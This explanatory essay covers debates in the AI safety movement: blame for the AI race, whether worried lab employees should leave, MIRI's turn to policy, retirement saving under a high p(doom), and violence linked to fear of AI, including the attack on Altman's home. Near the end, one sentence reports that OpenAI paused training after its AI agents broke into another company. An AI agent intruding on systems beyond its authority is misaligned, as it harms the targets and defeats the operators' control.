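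In 2026 members of the movement argued on X about who was to blame for the AI race. Rob Bensinger of MIRI accused effective altruists of being a major early source of money and talent for two leading companies that were "burning the commons". He is usually sceptical of blaming individuals for the race, because someone else might have done the same work, but he thinks this excuse is weaker for effective altruists because their mix of abilities and beliefs was so unusual. Alexander answered that MIRI was "directly responsible" for the situation, because it had introduced DeepMind to its funders, drawn Musk and Altman to AI, and made Silicon Valley excited about superintelligence.

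So each accused the other's part of the movement of helping the race, and neither argued that the movement as a whole had nothing to do with it. This is fairly good evidence that the movement bears some responsibility, though not that it started the race. Rationalist money and arguments were not needed for the 2012 breakthrough in neural networks or for the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. Google would presumably have pursued both without DeepMind. The movement more likely brought the race forward and added competitors to it.

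Alexander guesses that without safety-minded founders and staff, the danger from AI would have come a couple of years later. He doesn't think bringing it forward did much harm. He thinks the extra years would have been pointless, because people become alarmed about AI as they see it improve, so the alarm would have come later too.

His argument about alarm is plausible, since politicians took little interest before ChatGPT. But some preparations don't depend on seeing powerful AI. Mathematicians could have spent two more years on alignment theory, and engineers could have spent them developing ways to check that a country is keeping to a treaty.

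Landau-Taylor has a different reason to doubt the value of delay. He thinks American institutions are getting worse, so if superintelligence were coming soon, he would rather it came before they declined further, though he sees no good reason to expect it soon. His accusation is therefore narrower than it sounds. He can say that the movement failed by its own standards, but by his standards speeding up AI may have done little harm or even some good.

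He also predicts that warning governments will backfire the way warning entrepreneurs did, and that the United States will respond by developing AI for military purposes. Because of China, Trump has refused to slow down, which fits this prediction. But private companies still do the research, and some of them have asked for laws to slow it.

Nothing in this history suggests that the early donors were lying about their fears. A stronger complaint is that they knew publicity and funding might speed up AI and went ahead without working out whether the benefits outweighed that risk.

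Bensinger also complained that Amodei and people around Open Philanthropy act as if alignment will succeed unless someone proves it impossible, but assume that governments can't cooperate unless someone proves they can. Engineers wouldn't open a bridge just because nobody had proved it would fall. Alexander replied by quoting Karnofsky, who has put his p(doom) at 50% and said that if everyone thought as he did, "we would probably just pause AI development". A LessWrong commenter who often talks to Open Philanthropy's former AI staff thought the complaint was somewhat reasonable about Anthropic but completely wrong about those staff. If the commenter is right, critics shouldn't treat funders and companies as sharing one set of beliefs.

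### Should worried employees leave?

An employee who leaves a frontier developer gives up much less influence over the race than a company that stops, but also takes a much smaller risk. The effect of leaving depends partly on the job. Coxon worked on pretraining, so he had a more direct reason to leave than a colleague who looks for signs of deception in finished models.

People who stay to work on alignment can say that they need access to the best models, that the company might replace them with somebody less worried, and that they can object from inside when managers take risks. Their presence has sometimes mattered, as when safety staff at Anthropic got a release postponed in 2025. OpenAI's superalignment team had much less success getting the computing power its managers had promised.

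The case for leaving is that good researchers help a company even when they work on safety. They make it more attractive to other recruits, and their research can improve its products. For example, researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to align AI. The method has people rate a model's answers and trains the model towards the ones they prefer, which also made ChatGPT pleasant enough to use that OpenAI could sell it.

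Dickens suspects that career interests, as well as shares, bias safety researchers. Many safety researchers trained in machine learning and enjoy it, and they often conclude that doing machine learning is the best way to make AI safe. A pause might end their research, so he wonders whether those who oppose one do so for ethical reasons or because it would interfere with their careers.

This suspicion is reasonable and testable. Irving's version of a pause would move staff from capability research to alignment, so safety researchers would keep their jobs and gain colleagues. If career interests explain their opposition to a pause, they should oppose a complete halt but welcome Irving's version. If they oppose both equally, they probably have some other reason.

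Nanda, who works at Google DeepMind, told Dickens that he knows many safety researchers at the companies who sincerely care about extinction. He said that some are willing to give up credit for their work if it helps, and often worry that their team's work isn't relevant enough. He would be shocked if as many as half of those he had in mind were not highly motivated by the danger, and noted that people who only wanted to do enjoyable machine learning could do so in many other places. He is defending his friends and his own career, but he also knows these people far better than most critics do. He thought it more reasonable to be suspicious of senior leaders, who have messier incentives.

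Dickens also objected that people in AI safety call evidence of rapid progress "exciting", though he couldn't find the examples he remembered when he looked for them. Nanda replied that anyone who felt the full weight of every advance would soon burn out and leave the field. People can also find an advance interesting and still care about the harm it might do.

Dickens's main example shows how easily people mistake a difference in values for hypocrisy. He had thought Epoch AI existed to reduce the risk of extinction. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, thinks there is a 15% chance that AI turns out bad for people overall, but he supports faster development, partly because his family and friends could benefit. Dickens finds this very hard to justify, but Sevilla has been open about it, and his conduct fits what he says. Dickens guesses that for every organisation as open as Epoch, at least three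 only pretend to care about extinction, but he offers no count to support this.

Employees who stay can still ask their companies to try harder to slow the race. In the discussion of Dickens's post, one commenter put the chance that Anthropic could arrange a meaningful agreement with OpenAI and Google at 1% or 2%. Another guessed 10% and suggested that Anthropic hire a team of top negotiators to work on one full-time. If the stakes are anything like what Anthropic's staff say, even a 1% chance of an agreement would justify the negotiators' salaries.

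The employees' letter of July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, called for ways to slow automated AI development. People who stay because rivals would carry on without them should want this, since it would slow their rivals too. The letter is therefore some evidence that the replacement argument is more than an excuse. Two months later, Amodei gave an essay almost the same title, though that doesn't prove the letter persuaded him. But signing carried fairly little risk, especially with so many colleagues doing the same. Promising to leave by a certain date unless the companies acted would have been riskier.

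### MIRI and the campaigners

MIRI is the clearest case of an organisation changing its work to fit its beliefs. It spent most of its history on the mathematics of aligning AI. By 2023 its leaders had concluded that this research would not succeed in time and that further AI development would by default cause human extinction. In January 2024 MIRI announced that it was putting policy and public communication first, though it continued some technical research.

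MIRI could more easily have continued the research it was known for, which donors already funded. The change is evidence against the claim that nobody in AI safety acts on a high p(doom), though it doesn't show that MIRI's leaders are right or that they are open-minded about their beliefs.

MIRI and other campaigners have more trouble explaining how a pause would end. Landau-Taylor says most of them can't explain why slower development would be more careful. He makes an exception for Yudkowsky, who hopes that people will use a long halt to learn how to make humans much more intelligent, and that these enhanced humans will then be able to build safe AI. Landau-Taylor thinks this is a bad plan, but accepts that it would help if all its assumptions were true. He estimates that even an extremely fast programme would need about fifty years, half to develop the technology and half for the first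 enhanced children to grow up.

A fifty-year halt would be a huge demand, and governments would have to monitor computer use closely to enforce it. People can object to this without doubting that Yudkowsky means it. Other campaigners want less, such as a few years to build better safeguards, and they need to say which safeguards.

Alexander instead complains that MIRI and some people at PauseAI undermine every approach except their own. He wants different groups to try different plans, because all of them will probably fail. But MIRI thinks even a safety-minded company's work is dangerous, so it can't support such a company as one of several useful experiments. Campaigners have also taken their case directly to Anthropic. On 19 November, the day of Anthropic's share sale, Zvi listed a protest at the company among the ways for readers to get involved.

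### Do believers live as if the end were near?

Sceptics sometimes ask why people who expect AI to kill everyone still pay into pensions, buy houses and have children. A few do live differently. One discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum is titled *No one in my org puts money in their pension*.

But a high p(doom) justifies smaller changes than many people expect. *How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, a 2025 draft on the same forum, proposes multiplying what you would normally save by your estimate of the chance that AI will not have transformed the world before you retire. Someone who would normally save $10,000 a year, and who puts that chance at 60%, would save $6,000.

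The rule may cut savings too much, because retiring with nothing is so unpleasant. Suppose a person divides a fixed sum between working life and an equally long retirement, earns no interest, and gains the same satisfaction from each doubling of their spending. If *s* is the chance that their savings will be useful, they do best to save *s*/(1 + *s*) of the sum.

| Chance that savings will be of use | Share of the sum to save | Compared with what they would normally save | Under the forum's rule |
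|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| 80% | 44% | 89% | 80% |
| 50% | 33% | 67% | 50% |
| 10% | 9% | 18% | 10% |

If extinction were the only thing that could make savings useless, someone with a p(doom) of 20% would save about a tenth less than normal. Nobody could detect this from their bank statements. Someone who shares MIRI's estimate of 90% should save much less, unless they expect a treaty or some other change to lower the risk.

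AI could also lead to outcomes other than extinction. *Rational retirement plans*, a LessWrong post, argues that superintelligence might make everyone as comfortable as the rich are now, so people needn't plan more than twenty years ahead. One commenter replied that short timelines might justify saving less, but that it would be very bad to reach old age with no savings if superintelligence didn't arrive. Another summarised Zvi's advice, which was to keep saving because money will be useful in some futures. For instance, if AI took most jobs but property rights survived, savings might matter more than they do now.

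Having a pension account proves even less. In the United States, retirement accounts have tax advantages and protect some savings from creditors, and savers can withdraw their contributions from a Roth account without penalty. Another commenter therefore thought a Roth account was better than an ordinary taxable one even for someone certain that the world would end by 2030.

People also live fairly normally with large risks to their own lives. An American man of 65 has roughly a one in five chance of dying within ten years. He may write a will or take a trip he has put off, but he probably still goes to the dentist. The risk from AI threatens his grandchildren too, which gives him more reason to vote, donate or campaign than to spend his savings.

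Changing careers makes sense for people who could do useful work on the problem, but many can't, and there aren't enough jobs for everyone who wants one. A nurse who puts the risk at 20% may do more good by staying a nurse and writing to her representative. Critics would have a better case against someone with relevant skills and a high p(doom) who takes a job making AI more capable and can't explain why that helps.

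### Why don't believers turn to violence?

Whether people use force against an AI company is a poor test of whether they believe it will kill everyone. Some critics argue that anyone who really expected this would use force to stop it, so people who remain peaceful don't believe their own warnings. But many people who oppose abortion think it is the killing of children, and although hardly any of them attack clinics, few people conclude that the rest are pretending.

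People in the movement give several reasons for rejecting violence. They say that attacking people is wrong, and that someone who feels sure an attack would save the world should distrust that feeling. They also say an attack wouldn't work, because other people and companies would continue the research and the public would turn against anyone associated with the attack. And campaigners want laws and a treaty, which require the support of voters and governments. Anyone who accepts one of these reasons can fear AI greatly and remain peaceful.

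A treaty would need enforcement. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote that states should be prepared to destroy a data centre that broke an international ban on training advanced AI. Some LessWrong readers thought this was the same kind of policy that states already apply to nuclear weapons, but worried that others would read it as a call for private attacks. Another replied that states rarely go to war over breaches of arms treaties, and that people should treat such a proposal far more seriously than an ordinary law. Critics can fairly object to the risk of war, but military action by governments under a treaty is very different from an attack by an individual.

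At least two recent cases have connected threats or violence with fear of AI. In one, OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices in November 2025 after an internal alert that an activist had expressed interest in physically harming its employees. Techdirt, citing Wired, adds that a member of OpenAI's security team saw no sign of "active threat activity" at the time. The activist was Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of the protest group Stop AI. According to Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI meet the anti AI groups facing questions* (2026), he had disappeared after allegedly assaulting another Stop AI leader in an argument in which he reportedly suggested giving up nonviolence. He was still missing in April 2026.

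According to Fortune, Stop AI said in April that it "has always adhered to nonviolent activism" and that it had removed Kirchner in 2025. The group's earlier statement about the lockdown of OpenAI's San Francisco offices had included the line "We WILL win". A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices* thought the line inappropriate on a day when hundreds of people feared for their safety. PauseAI US, which had organised a protest with Kirchner in February 2024, said the protest was lawful and nonviolent, and that its own mission was to deliver "a moral message, never a threat".

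On 10 April 2026 someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in San Francisco. Bloomberg's *Texas Man Charged With Attempted Murder of Sam Altman* (2026) reports that nobody was hurt. Prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, with attempted murder and other crimes, and say he also threatened to burn down OpenAI's headquarters. The federal complaint says he had written about "our impending extinction", according to Daily Sabah's *Man attacking home of OpenAI boss charged with attempted murder* (2026).

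He has pleaded not guilty. His lawyer told reporters in May that he had publicly supported peaceful measures against the danger of AI and was having a mental health crisis (Associated Press, 2026). In July she said he had been suffering from acute psychosis, and the court set a preliminary hearing for 19 August (ABC7 San Francisco, *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home*, 2026). The judge who refused him bail accepted that he might be seriously ill but pointed to the "lengthy" time he had spent preparing (Courthouse News).

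In *I Spoke to the Man Accused of Trying to Kill Sam Altman*, the journalist Andy Mills (2026) describes finding Moreno-Gama months earlier on a Stop AI chat server, where Moreno-Gama asked whether he would get banned for talking about violence. He then told one of Mills's colleagues privately that he was interested in attacking technology executives. If the account is accurate, he had considered violence well before April, even if illness contributed to what happened that night.

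If prosecutors are right about the motive, fear of AI can contribute to violence, and campaigners shouldn't dismiss this because the accused may be ill. But two cases are too few to show how often this happens, and among AI researchers alone, hundreds put the risk of catastrophe at 10% or more. The April attack doesn't seem to have slowed OpenAI. The company did pause training that summer, but because its agents had broken into another company.

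Critics also disagree about what kind of talk makes violence more likely. Techdirt links the threat at OpenAI to warnings of doom. Combs (2026), in *'AI evangelism' is contributing to anti-tech extremism, experts say*, reports the concern that people become desperate when they hear that disruptive AI is inevitable. These could both be true, because someone who hears that AI will kill everyone and that nobody can stop it may feel that there is no lawful way to help. Campaigners can avoid suggesting that AI is unstoppable, without softening their warnings, by telling people what a treaty would require and how to support one. They should also ban anyone who proposes an attack and report credible threats to the police.
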